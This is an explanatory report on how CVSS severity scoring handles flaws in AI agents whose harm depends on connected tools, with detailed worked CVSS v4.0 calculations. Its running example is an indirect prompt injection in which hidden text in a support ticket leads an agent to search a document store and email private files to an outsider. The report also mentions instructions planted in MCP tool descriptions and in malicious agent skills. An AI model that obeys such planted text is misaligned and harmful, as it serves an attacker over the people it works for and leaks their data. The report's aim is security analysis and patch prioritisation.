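# CVSS and AI agents: can a fixed severity score rank flaws whose impact depends on connected tools?

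## Severity scores, AI agents and the tools they connect to

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public standard for rating the severity of software security flaws from 0 to 10. Software makers and public databases attach CVSS scores to the flaws they announce, and security teams use the scores to help decide what to repair first. The standard dates from 2005 and developed around servers, operating systems and network equipment. Organisations now also run AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other software, such as a search function, a database or an email account. The damage a flaw in an agent can do depends heavily on which software the agent can call.

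Suppose a company has an agent that summarises support tickets. A stranger files a ticket with a few lines of white text at the bottom, and the model follows those lines as though the company had written them. If the agent can only read tickets and write summaries, the result is a bad summary that might mislead whoever reads it. The same weakness can do more harm if the agent can also search the company's document store and send email, because the stranger can then make it mail private files to an outside address.

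A second flaw might let anyone crash the ticket system for an afternoon. A company with an agent that has no connected tools would probably fix this bug before the flaw in the agent, while a company with a connected agent would probably do the reverse. One published score per flaw gives both companies the same order. CVSS lets each user adjust a score for local conditions, so the remaining question is how well a fixed score can rank flaws when most of the harm comes from the connected tools.

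### Vulnerabilities and CVE identifiers

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can use such a flaw to read or change data without permission, or to stop a system from working.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each one gets an identifier so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. For example, CVE-2024-23897 refers to a flaw in Jenkins, a program that software teams use to build their products. Organisations authorised by the programme, often the software makers themselves, assign the identifiers and publish a short record describing each flaw.

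The catalogue holds one record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. Everybody therefore scores the same unit, a flaw in a component. A record for the ticket agent would describe the agent product and the affected versions. It would not normally include the document store that one customer had connected.

### CVSS and its four metric groups

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a US government advisory body, did the research that led to the first version of CVSS in February 2005. That spring the council chose the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, to develop the standard further, and FIRST still owns it. Version 2 followed in 2007, version 3.0 in 2015 and version 3.1 in 2019. FIRST released the current version, 4.0, on 1 November 2023. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides its metrics into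 four groups. Each metric is a question about the flaw with a short, fixed list of answers. Base metrics cover what stays constant over time and across users. Threat metrics cover what changes over time, chiefly whether attackers already have working exploit code. Environmental metrics cover what is particular to one user's systems. Supplemental metrics provide extra information and do not affect the score. A score that uses only the base metrics is a base score, which version 4.0 labels CVSS-B.

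The vendor, or someone acting for it, usually sets the base metrics, and the customer is supposed to add the threat and environmental ones. FIRST's CVSS working group explains in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that vendors leave context out because they may not know how customers deploy their products. The base score therefore assumes a "reasonable worst case", meaning a plausible, high-impact situation that fits how people typically deploy the product. A typical deployment is hard to define for a ticket agent that some customers run without connected tools and others connect to systems across the company.

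### Who uses the scores

Organisations most often use severity scores to decide which flaws to patch first. A scan of a large network can find far more flaws than staff can repair in a week, so sorting by score is the obvious approach. FIRST divides the scale into bands for this purpose: low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0). Many bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, also tie the payment to severity.

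Rules and contracts use the severity bands to set deadlines for fixing flaws. In 2019, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix critical and high vulnerabilities on systems reachable from the internet, according to Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching*. The payment card industry set a numerical limit. Merchants who process credit cards had to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more, FIRST wrote in the *User Guide* for version 3.1. With such a limit, the difference between 3.9 and 4.0 can decide whether a merchant passes.

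The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and for years it added its own score to every CVE Record, even when the submitter had already supplied one. Staff analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025 but could not keep up with submissions, which had grown by 263% since 2020. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would analyse only priority cases immediately and would no longer routinely add a second score. The priority cases are flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws affecting federal systems, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). For many other flaws, the submitter's score is now the only one customers will find.

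CISA has meanwhile moved federal deadlines away from the severity bands. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive from June, the deadline for a fix depends on four questions:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable system?

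Agencies have three days when all four answers are at their worst, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). They must start working to the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules, and it will revoke the certification of any that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026).

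Exposure is the only fact about the deployment that the directive considers, and each agency has to establish it for itself. CISA publishes one set of answers to the other three questions, including the one about impact, for each CVE identifier. This sensibly avoids repeated work for a flaw in a web server. It helps less with the ticket agent, because the impact question covers only control of the vulnerable system and leaves out the mailbox connected to it.

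### Severity, risk and rank

Severity combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how bad the effects would be. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to attack a particular system and what its owner would lose. The CVSS working group gives the example of the same network equipment being used in a high-security government facility and for public WiFi at a music festival. A flaw in the equipment has the same base score in both places, but the risk to each operator is quite different.

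The people who publish the scores are blunt about this. The sentence "CVSS is not a measure of risk" stands near the top of NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, and in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) the advice is not to use base scores alone to assess risk. One reason is the treatment of threat. Unless a customer fills in the threat metric, the calculation assumes that attackers have a working exploit, although by the CVSS SIG's estimate only three to five percent of catalogued vulnerabilities have a known one. (FIRST runs a separate system, EPSS, that estimates the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days.)

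Many organisations treat the base score as a measure of risk anyway. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute complained about this years ago, as reported in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. Their colleagues at CERT/CC, the institute's vulnerability coordination centre, go further in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, arguing that temporal and environmental considerations "should be primary, not optional as they are in CVSS". FIRST takes the milder view that the base score is a sound starting point and customers should add the context. Both sides accept that the base score is incomplete, but they disagree about whether context can be an optional last step. That disagreement matters more for agents, where context may account for most of the harm.

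CVSS scores look like measurements, but version 4.0 derives them from something much closer to a ranking. Four kilograms is twice two, and the step from two to three kilograms equals the step from three to four, whereas a ranking gives only an order.

FIRST built the ranking from expert judgement. The base, threat and environmental metrics allow about 15 million combinations of answers, too many to rank one by one, so the working group sorted them into 270 sets of roughly similar severity. Experts compared the sets, and the group fed the results into Elo, the method used to rate chess players. The gap in Elo points between two sets predicts how often an expert would call the higher set more severe. The group then had to fit the ranking to the familiar scale, which has only 101 possible scores. Five members marked where the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical should fall. The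 group averaged their choices and compressed the sets in each band into the scores available there.

After that squeezing, the distances between scores no longer mean what they did in the Elo ratings. An 8.0 is not twice as bad as a 4.0, and the step from 6.0 to 7.0 may not equal the step from 8.0 to 9.0. Arithmetic on the scores is therefore questionable. This matters for AIVSS, a scoring system for agents from the software security non-profit OWASP, because it adds an agent-related amount to a CVSS base score.

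Even the ranking is approximate when scores are close. CERT/CC, citing the version 3.1 documentation, put the intended accuracy at plus or minus half a point, so a flaw scored 8.9 has roughly a 40% chance of belonging in the critical band. A high score can also result from missing information, because NVD analysts assume the worst and assign a 10.0 when a vendor discloses a vulnerability without any details.

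It is fair to expect CVSS to rank flaws in AI agents in a usable order. If flaw A scores well above flaw B, A should usually be worse.

### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it plan and act through tools. A tool is any function the program will run at the model's request, such as "search tickets" or "send email". The program gives the model the user's task and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to run one of them, and the program runs it and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the task is done.

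Developers used to write a separate connection for each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that gives them a common way to connect tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the server lists each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it accepts, and the AI application picks and calls tools as needed.

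MCP servers can have flaws of their own. The security company PortSwigger points out in *MCP server vulnerabilities* that an MCP server exposed by a website has the usual weaknesses of a web interface and accepts requests from any client that can send them. These flaws fit the CVE catalogue and CVSS fairly well. But each server also adds to what an attacker can reach through a weakness elsewhere in the agent, and a score for the server's own code leaves that out.

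The weakness in the ticket example is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. It works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the ticket's contents all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should follow. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text is in material the agent is processing for someone else. An attacker who controls an MCP server can also put instructions in a tool's description, which the model treats as trusted context.

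In the connected version of the ticket agent, the attack begins when the agent fetches the ticket containing the hidden lines. The model outputs a request to search the document store, and the program runs the search. The model then outputs a request to email the results, and the program sends the email. Both tools worked as their makers intended, so an engineer who inspected either one would find nothing to repair. Yang and colleagues note that weaknesses in agent behaviour appear only at runtime and through interaction, and that reading the source code generally does not reveal them.

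An agent's tool set consists of the tools and servers it can use at a given moment, along with their permissions. It can change between sessions. A user can connect or remove an MCP server, and an administrator can turn read access into write access. An operator can also change the tools a server offers while the agent stays connected to it.

On Monday, a ticket agent may only be able to write summaries. On Tuesday, somebody in sales connects it to the document store and a mailbox so that it can answer customers directly. The agent's code hasn't changed, so there is no new CVE Record and the vendor's base score stays the same. If the company calculated an environmental score on Monday, that score is now out of date because it doesn't account for the new connections.

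## How the CVSS base score is assigned and calculated

To give the ticket agent's flaw a base score, the vendor would answer eleven questions, one for each base metric. Five are about how hard the flaw is to exploit. Three are about how badly an attack harms the vulnerable system, which is the system that contains the flaw, and three are about how badly it harms subsequent systems, meaning any others the attack harms. A calculator turns the answers into a number. The same answers always give the same score, so analysts use judgement only in choosing the answers.

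### The eleven questions

FIRST's specification gives each base metric between two and four possible answers.

| Metric | Question | Answers, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away can an attacker exploit the flaw? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Must the attacker get around a security defence? | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Does the attack depend on particular conditions in the way the system runs? | None, Present |
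| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None, Low, High |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must another person take part? | None, Passive, Active |
| Vulnerable system: confidentiality (VC), integrity (VI), availability (VA) | How much of each does the vulnerable system lose? | High, Low, None |
| Subsequent systems: confidentiality (SC), integrity (SI), availability (SA) | How much of each do other systems lose? | High, Low, None |

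Analysts record the answers in a vector string, which pairs each metric's abbreviation with the first letter of the chosen answer. In the example string used below, the exploitability answers are `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N`, followed by the impact answers `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`. The letter N stands for Network after AV and for None everywhere else. An attacker can exploit this flaw across a network without an account or anyone's help. The impact on the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability is high, and other systems are unaffected. The CVSS SIG, FIRST's working group, uses the string for a network device that an attacker can take over completely.

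Confidentiality impact is rated High when all confidentiality is lost, or when an attacker gets only some restricted information but its disclosure does direct, serious damage, as with an administrator's password. The theft of a few sensitive files can therefore count as High.

Several of the exploitability questions, including Attack Vector, are awkward to answer for prompt injection. FIRST's User Guide says to answer Local if one system receives malicious data over a network and passes it to a separate system that contains the flaw. The guide's example is a browser that downloads a malicious document, which an office program then opens. If the vulnerable system receives the data over the network itself, the answer is Network. A ticket agent that fetches tickets over its own connection would therefore get Network, while one that reads ticket files another program has saved to disk would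 probably get Local, even though the attacker files the same ticket in both cases.

No base metric records how often an attack succeeds, although a prompt injection may work on one attempt in five. Attack Complexity covers only the defences an attacker has to evade and explicitly excludes the number of attempts. Attack Requirements comes closer, because FIRST's examples include race conditions, where an attack succeeds only if events happen in the right order and the attacker may have to try repeatedly. A model's unpredictability isn't really a race condition, though, so an analyst could defend scoring this metric as either None or Present.

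The User Interaction metric depends on whether a person starts the agent. FIRST defines a user as an authorised human, so an agent that handles each new ticket automatically needs no user interaction. If an employee has to ask the agent to summarise the ticket, the value is more likely Passive, since the specification also counts a process that a user starts as user interaction.

For the six impact metrics, analysts count only what the attacker gains from the attack. Someone who could already read a file and can now change it has caused a loss of integrity, but no loss of confidentiality. Analysts also count only outcomes they are confident the attacker can reach. Suppose a web server discloses its administrator password to a stranger. The stranger might use it to take over the server, but under the User Guide the analyst records only the loss of confidentiality unless the stranger is known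 to have somewhere to use the password. If a local user obtains the same password, the analyst records High for confidentiality, integrity and availability, because that user can log out and log back in as the administrator.

The vendor of the ticket agent has the same problem with its customers' tools. It knows that a stranger can make the model try to send an email, but not whether a given customer has connected a mailbox.

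### What counts as intrinsic

Base metrics are meant to be intrinsic to the flaw, but a flaw's effects vary between users, so FIRST has rules about which deployment the analyst should assume.

The analyst bases the score on the reasonable worst case. According to the User Guide's glossary, the analyst discounts any high-impact path to exploitation that is unreasonably unlikely. The worst remaining path should be one that an experienced analyst could foresee and a security team would have to act on. The analyst also assumes that the attacker knows the target well, including its usual configuration and default defences. A firewall rule that one customer has written counts towards that customer's environmental score, not the base score.

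Another rule is that if an attack works only in a specific configuration, the analyst scores the vulnerable system as though it were in that configuration. This makes sense for a web server with an optional module. A flaw in the module matters only to customers who have switched it on, and they need a score that describes their situation.

The configuration rule seems to require the ticket agent's vendor to assume a document store and a mailbox, because the theft needs both. But a different attack needs a payment system, and another needs an administrator's account with a cloud provider. The only limit on how many tools to assume is the word "reasonable", which doesn't help much when there is no typical installation to go by.

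It is also unclear whether a connected tool counts as configuration. An analyst could instead treat the mailbox as one of the "deployment and execution conditions" that Attack Requirements covers, and set that metric to Present. The configuration rule, under which specific configurations should not affect any base metric, seems to forbid this. FIRST's examples for Attack Requirements are race conditions and the need for an attacker to get onto the network path between two machines. These are obstacles during an attack, unlike a mailbox the customer has chosen to connect.

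FIRST allows more than one base score for a flaw when the metrics differ between product versions, platforms or operating systems. The vendor must say what each score applies to, and if it publishes only one, it must publish the highest. An agent vendor could therefore score a read-only edition separately from an edition that sends email. It couldn't score every tool set separately, because ten optional tools already allow 1,024 combinations.

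### Where the vulnerable system ends

An analyst has to decide where the vulnerable system ends before dividing the harm between the two sets of impact metrics. FIRST defines a "system of interest" as computing logic that runs in an environment with a coherent function and set of security policies. A product that serves some purpose for its customer normally counts as one system, and anything that works exclusively for that product is part of the same system. In FIRST's example, a smart speaker has a database that nothing else uses. If a flaw in the database makes the speaker malfunction, both are part of the vulnerable system.

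By this test, an MCP server that a company wrote only for its ticket agent is part of the agent. The document store is a separate system because staff and other programs also use it. The mail server is separate too. Stealing files from the store would count as harm to a subsequent system.

Some of the User Guide's examples fit this test easily. If an attacker breaks out of a virtual machine and reads files on the host computer, the host is a subsequent system. Other examples are less straightforward. When a flaw in a web application lets an attacker query its database, the database usually counts as part of the vulnerable system, on the assumption that the application and database share credentials. In another example, an application already gives its users restricted access to resources it shares with other components. Under the guide, an attacker who abuses that access to reach things they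 shouldn't does no harm to a subsequent system, because a valid path across the boundary already existed.

The connected ticket agent has a valid path of this kind, because its operator gave it a login to the document store so that it could search there. The stolen files count as harm to the vulnerable system under the guide's example, but as harm to a subsequent system under the system-of-interest test. None of FIRST's examples involves an agent, and both readings seem defensible, but the choice between them changes the score by a full point.

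### Software libraries and MCP servers

The User Guide's section on software libraries is its closest equivalent to advice on MCP servers. A library is code that other programs include, and its developers often can't know which programs will use it. The User Guide tells analysts to score the library for the reasonable worst case and, where possible, to write down their assumptions.

The guide's example is a library that converts images. Some programs that use it will accept images from strangers on the internet and pass them to it unchecked, so the analyst sets Attack Vector to Network. If some of those programs run with ordinary privileges and others with high privileges, the analyst assumes high. The maker of each product that includes the library should then rescore the flaw for that product. If the product opens only local files, Attack Vector changes to Local. If it never calls the faulty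 function, the score is 0.

The developer of an MCP server is in a similar position. A server that reads files might run on a locked-down test machine or under an administrator's account on a laptop. Under the guidance, the developer should assume the more powerful account and state that assumption, which helps customers who read the advisory as well as the score.

The second round of scoring is harder to reproduce with MCP. The library guidance relies on a product maker who knows how the product uses the library. With MCP, the customer often puts the combination together, sometimes by adding one line to a settings file, and the finished product may have no vendor. The customer then has to rescore the flaw using the environmental metrics.

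An MCP server returns its results to a model that may follow instructions in them, whereas a library returns its results to code written in advance. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads when it needs them. According to the paper, a skill "is not a passive library" because the agent interprets it and acts on it, and the harm may appear only when the parts interact. The paper studies deliberately malicious skills, so its results are little evidence about honest mistakes in MCP servers, but the mechanism is much the same. Its evaluation uses five agent-specific ratings alongside a conventional severity score, including one for how much more dangerous a skill becomes in combination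 with others.

### From eleven answers to a number

Once the analyst has chosen the metric values, the calculator sorts them into six groups, labelled EQ1 to EQ6. Each group has two or three levels, and level 0 is the most severe.

| Group | What it combines | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ1 | AV, PR, UI | All three at their most severe | Anything in between | Physical access needed, or none of the three at its most severe |
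| EQ2 | AC, AT | Both at their most severe | Anything else | (no such level) |
| EQ3 | VC, VI, VA | VC and VI both High | At least one High, but not both VC and VI | None High |
| EQ4 | SC, SI, SA | Danger to human safety | At least one High | None High |
| EQ5 | Threat metric | Attacks or attack tools reported | Only proof-of-concept code public | Neither reported |
| EQ6 | VC, VI, VA and the customer's priorities | High loss of something the customer rates High | Anything else | (no such level) |

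EQ3 and EQ6 overlap, and only five combinations of their levels can occur. Multiplying these 5 combinations by the 3 levels of EQ1, 2 of EQ2, 3 of EQ4 and 3 of EQ5 gives 270 sets. FIRST's experts compared the severity of these sets, and each has a fixed score in a lookup table.

A base score can draw on only 36 of the macrovectors, the sets into which CVSS v4.0 groups vectors. If nobody has filled in the threat metric or the customer's priorities, both default to their worst values, so EQ5 stays at level 0 and EQ6 follows from EQ3. EQ4 cannot reach its top level, because only a customer can record a danger to human safety in a way that affects the score. The eleven base metrics allow 104,976 different vectors. Those with no impact score 0, and the rest all fall into these 36 sets.

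The example string's exploitability metrics all have their most severe values, so EQ1 and EQ2 are at level 0. EQ3 and EQ6 are also at level 0 because VC and VI are both High, and EQ5 is at 0 by default. EQ4 is at level 2 because the flaw does not harm other systems. In order from EQ1 to EQ6, the levels form the code 000200. Debian's *constants4.py*, a file from a software package that calculates CVSS scores, contains the full lookup table, which lists a score of 9.3 for 000200.

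The table entry is the score of the most severe vectors in the set. The calculator subtracts a little for milder ones:

score = M − (1/n) × Σ (Mᵢ − Lᵢ) × dᵢ / Dᵢ

M and every Mᵢ are the table entry for the flaw's own set. Lᵢ is the entry for the set one level lower in group i. dᵢ is the number of steps between the flaw's answers and the most severe ones in its set, and Dᵢ is the largest number of steps the set allows. The sum runs over the n groups that have a lower level, counting EQ3 and EQ6 as one group. The calculator then rounds the result to one decimal place.

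For the example string, every dᵢ that counts is zero, so the score stays at 9.3. If an attacker could exploit the flaw only locally, EQ1 would move to level 1, and the table entry for 100200 is 8.7. The most severe answers in that set include an attack from an adjacent network, and a local attack is one step milder out of a possible four. The entry one EQ1 level further down is 7.0, so EQ1 contributes (8.7 − 7.0) × 1/4, or about 0.43. Three other groups also have a lower level but contribute zero, so the average deduction across the four is about 0.11. Subtracting that from 8.7 gives 8.59, which rounds to 8.6, the same figure the CVSS SIG gives in its guide.

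The averaging keeps these deductions small, so the score depends mostly on which set a flaw is in. Moving to another set can also make little difference to the score. If the example flaw had an attack requirement, EQ2 would move to level 1 and the score would drop only from 9.3 to 9.2.

### How much harm to other systems counts

SC, SI and SA have 27 possible combinations of values. In a base score, EQ4 sorts these into two levels: the 19 combinations with at least one High are level 1, and the 8 with none are level 2. A flaw that exposes one company mailbox can therefore be at the same level as a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of every connected system.

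At level 2, choosing Low instead of None usually doesn't change the score, although FIRST wanted every change in an answer to do so where possible. There is no lower level, so the calculator leaves EQ4 out of the deduction. Following the steps in Debian's *cvss4.py*, the program that uses the table, the example string scores 9.3 whether the harm to other systems is None or Low in all three respects. The choice matters only if the flaw does no harm to the vulnerable system, because a flaw with no impact anywhere scores 0.

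Raising all three subsequent-system metrics to High moves the example string to set 000100, which scores 10.0. An attacker who could already take over the vulnerable system can now do the same to everything connected to it, and the score rises by 0.7. Most of that increase comes from the first High, since setting SC to High and leaving the other two at None already gives 9.9.

Part of the reason is that a score of 9.3 has little room to rise. Milder flaws can gain more. Among the 36 sets available to base scores, 18 pairs differ only in EQ4, and the gap within a pair ranges from 0.3 to 3.5 points. The largest gap, between 2.3 and 5.8, is for flaws that are harder to exploit and do no High harm to the vulnerable system. Harm to other systems can therefore raise a version 4.0 score substantially, but the scoring distinguishes very few levels of that harm.

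The base score also gives harm to other systems less weight than harm to the vulnerable system. Swapping the two sets of impact metrics in the example string, so that the vulnerable system loses nothing and the other systems lose everything, lowers the score from 9.3 to 7.9 and the rating from critical to high. This weighting may fairly reflect expert opinion about servers and network devices, where an attacker usually wants control of the machine itself, but an attacker who takes over an agent usually wants the accounts and files it can reach.

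The ticket agent example assumes that the agent picks up tickets automatically, that anyone can file one and that the injection works reliably. If the agent only writes summaries, the flaw causes a Low loss of integrity and scores 6.9. If the agent can also leak sensitive files from the document store, the leak alone scores 8.7 when the analyst treats the store as part of the vulnerable system and 7.7 when it is treated as a subsequent system. The vendor could publish any of these three scores with a reasonable argument for it.

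### Scope in version 3.1

Many flaws still carry a score from version 3.1, and NVD offers a calculator for each version. Version 3.1 had only one set of impact metrics. A separate metric, Scope, recorded whether the harm went beyond the component that contained the flaw. Under FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, Scope was Unchanged if the harm stayed within the same security authority, which is the mechanism that controls access to the component. If the harm crossed into another security authority, Scope was Changed, and the analyst scored the impact on whichever component was harmed most.

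Version 3.1 also used an explicit formula, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out. Each impact metric has a weight: 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low and 0 for None. If a flaw only leaks data and that impact is rated High, its combined impact is 0.56. With Scope Unchanged, the formula multiplies this by 6.42 to get 3.595. The easiest possible attack adds 3.887, and the total of 7.482 rounds up to 7.5. With Scope Changed, the formula subtracts a small amount from 0.56 and multiplies the result by 7.52 to get 3.993. It then adds the same 3.887 and multiplies the sum by 1.08 to get 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6.

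Crossing a boundary therefore raised the score of a leak by 1.1 points in version 3.1. In version 4.0 it lowers the score by 1.0:

| A serious leak and nothing else, with the easiest possible attack | Files belong to the vulnerable system | Files belong to another system |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Version 4.0 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

The reversal comes from a change in what the metrics describe. Version 3.1 treated a flaw as more severe if its impact crossed from one component to another, regardless of the harm to the original component. Version 4.0 rates the impact on the vulnerable system and on other systems separately, so a flaw that leaves the vulnerable system unharmed adds nothing to the score for that part. When the impact on both is as high as possible, the score is 10.0 in either version.

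Version 4.0 does give customers more information. A vector with SC at High and VC at None shows where the damage falls, whereas Scope Changed showed only that it fell somewhere else. People also found Scope confusing and hard to measure, according to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) records a disagreement over CVE-2025-23385. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, chose Changed, but NVD chose Unchanged because its analyst found no mention of a security boundary being crossed.

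Version 4.0 dropped the metric, but an analyst still has to draw the boundary to determine which system the stolen files belong to before filling in VC or SC. For the ticket agent, drawing the boundary around the agent alone gives the higher score under 3.1 and the lower one under 4.0. A security team that sorts scores from both versions in a single list may rank two similar leaks differently only because their vendors used different versions.

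## How the environmental score adjusts for one deployment

A customer can use the environmental metrics to adjust the vendor's metric values. This changes the inputs but not the calculation. FIRST labels the result CVSS-BE, or CVSS-BTE if the customer has also filled in the threat metric, to distinguish it from the vendor's CVSS-B.

### Modified metrics and security requirements

Each of the eleven base metrics has a modified version, with an M in front of its abbreviation. If the vendor set Attack Vector to Network and the customer sets Modified Attack Vector (MAV) to Adjacent, the calculator uses Adjacent. If the customer leaves a modified metric blank, the calculator uses the base value.

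The customer can also set three security requirements, one each for confidentiality (CR), integrity (IR) and availability (AR). Each describes how much losing that property would matter to the organisation or the people connected with it. High means the loss would probably have a catastrophic effect, Medium a serious one and Low a limited one. A blank requirement counts as High, so filling one in can lower a score but never raise it.

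The effect can be surprisingly small. The CVSS SIG gives the example of screens that show the menu in a staff cafeteria. The menu is public, a wrong menu does little harm, and people can ask what's for lunch if the screens fail, so all three requirements may be Low. The SIG doesn't score this case, but if the screens had the 9.3 flaw from the example string, setting all three requirements to Low would reduce the score only to 8.9. The flaw would move from critical to high but still rank alongside some serious problems.

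### The Safety value

Two of the modified metrics, Modified Subsequent System Integrity (MSI) and Modified Subsequent System Availability (MSA), have an extra value, Safety. A customer can choose it if an attack could predictably cause injury that is at least "marginal" under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. "Marginal" here means major injuries to one or more people.

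Vendors can flag a danger to people only in the supplemental metrics, which don't affect the score. The customer's Safety value does affect it, because it moves the flaw to the top level of EQ4, which covers harm to other systems.

Suppose a hospital uses the ticket agent to summarise messages from patients. The vendor's score for an agent that only writes summaries was 6.9. If a corrupted summary could lead to a serious injury, the hospital can set MSI to Safety, and the score rises to 8.9.

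Confidentiality has no Safety value, so if an agent leaked the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, the customer could record a High loss of confidentiality but not the danger to that person.

### The worked example from 9.3 downwards

The SIG published its implementation guide in January 2026 to show customers how to use these metrics. Most of the guide rescores the 9.3 flaw as a company adds controls one at a time. The controls in this table are cumulative, and the last column gives the SIG's score with the threat metric also filled in.

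| Control added | Metric changed | Environmental metrics only | With the threat metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.3 | |
| Firewall | Attack Vector to Adjacent | 8.7 | |
| Intrusion prevention system | Attack Complexity to High | 7.7 | |
| System runs only at certain times | Attack Requirements to Present | 7.7 | |
| Access limited to administrators | Privileges Required to High | 7.3 | 6.4 (proof of concept) |
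| Documents checked in a sandbox | User Interaction to Active | 5.4 | 2.0 (unreported) |
| Encryption, read-only files and spare capacity | All three vulnerable-system impacts to Low | 1.0 | 0.1 (unreported) |

All the printed scores match what the scoring steps in Debian's program give for their vectors, but some of the labels beside them are misleading.

The guide shows the intrusion prevention system taking the score from 9.3 to 7.7, but the vector for that row also includes the firewall. With the intrusion prevention system alone, the score would be 9.2. The two controls lower the score far more together than separately because they move the flaw down a level in two different groups, and the table entry for that combination happens to be much lower.

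The next control, a restriction on when the system runs, leaves the score at 7.7. Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements share a group, EQ2, which has only two levels, and the intrusion prevention system has already moved the flaw to the lower one. The SIG drops this control from its later vectors, which doesn't change those scores either.

The 6.4 score is labeled "Unproven", although its vector and the accompanying text both describe proof-of-concept code as public. If nobody had published such code or reported an attack, the score would be 4.4.

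The threat metric also has an uneven effect. Changing it to Unreported lowers the original flaw's score from 9.3 to 8.1, a drop of 1.2 points. Making the same change after the document sandbox is applied lowers the score from 5.4 to 2.0, a drop of 3.4. A customer who sees only the final number can't tell how much of the reduction came from the company's own controls and how much from the absence of known attacks. The difference matters because an attacker can publish working attack code at any time, even if the company's controls stay the same.

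Some of the environmental steps are just as uneven. With confidentiality and integrity at Low and availability still High, the score is 4.4. Lowering availability as well takes it to 1.0, because the flaw then does no High harm to anything and falls into a much lower set.

The example also combines controls that would never all apply to one flaw. The SIG takes the timing restriction from a Jenkins flaw and the administrator restriction from a flaw in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. The document sandbox is for attacks that need a victim to open a file, so it would not stop the 9.3 flaw, which needs no victim. The sequence demonstrates the calculator, but a company shouldn't expect to lower a real 9.3 to 1.0 this way.

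### Controls and the ticket agent

Neither the standard nor the guide lists which controls justify which metric changes. The SIG leaves that decision to the customer, perhaps with an auditor, but recommends checking that a control works before counting it in the score. For an intrusion prevention system, that means confirming that it has a valid signature for the particular flaw.

This check matters for the ticket agent because several standard adjustments would be wrong. A firewall normally justifies changing Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent, but the malicious ticket arrives through the support form, whose traffic the firewall is set to allow. The SIG suggests that a company with an encryption policy could lower the confidentiality impact across all its workstations and servers. But the agent reads the document store through its own login, so the store decrypts the files for it, and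 an attacker who controls the agent gets readable text.

The SIG's account of the confidentiality metric is also confusing. The SIG describes the controls in this part of the guide as protecting the system itself, "not the data that is present on the system". But FIRST's specification defines confidentiality in terms of the information a system manages, and the SIG's own example, encrypting database columns, protects data. The specification's definition is the useful one for an agent that can leak documents.

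### Raising a score

FIRST says modified metrics are meant to record the "mitigations and compensating controls" in a given environment, but customers may also use them for circumstances that make a flaw worse. In its example, a function normally requires high privileges, but one company gives everybody administrative access without a login. That company can change Privileges Required from High to None. For a version of the 9.3 flaw that requires high privileges but is otherwise identical, this change would raise the score from 8.6 to 9.3.

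The specification's other two examples and every worked example in the SIG's guide lower the score. A base score assumes the reasonable worst case, so a flaw should be less severe than that for most customers. A customer with a compliance deadline also has a reason to look for mitigations first.

If a customer has connected more tools to an agent than the vendor assumed, the customer needs to raise the score. Suppose the vendor scored the ticket agent at 6.9 because the standard edition only writes summaries. A company that has given it access to confidential files can set Modified Subsequent System Confidentiality (MSC) to High, raising the score to 7.7. If an attacker could also alter and shut down the connected systems, the company can set the corresponding integrity and availability metrics (MSI and MSA) to High as well, for a score of 7.9. These three metrics can't raise this flaw's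 score any further unless someone could be injured, no matter how many systems the agent can reach.

### Missing guidance on connected systems

The SIG's guide has a table that matches information companies often keep about their equipment to the metrics it could help fill in. A record that a server sits behind a proxy helps with Attack Vector. Privilege settings help with Privileges Required, and load balancing with availability. The table covers eight modified metrics and the three security requirements.

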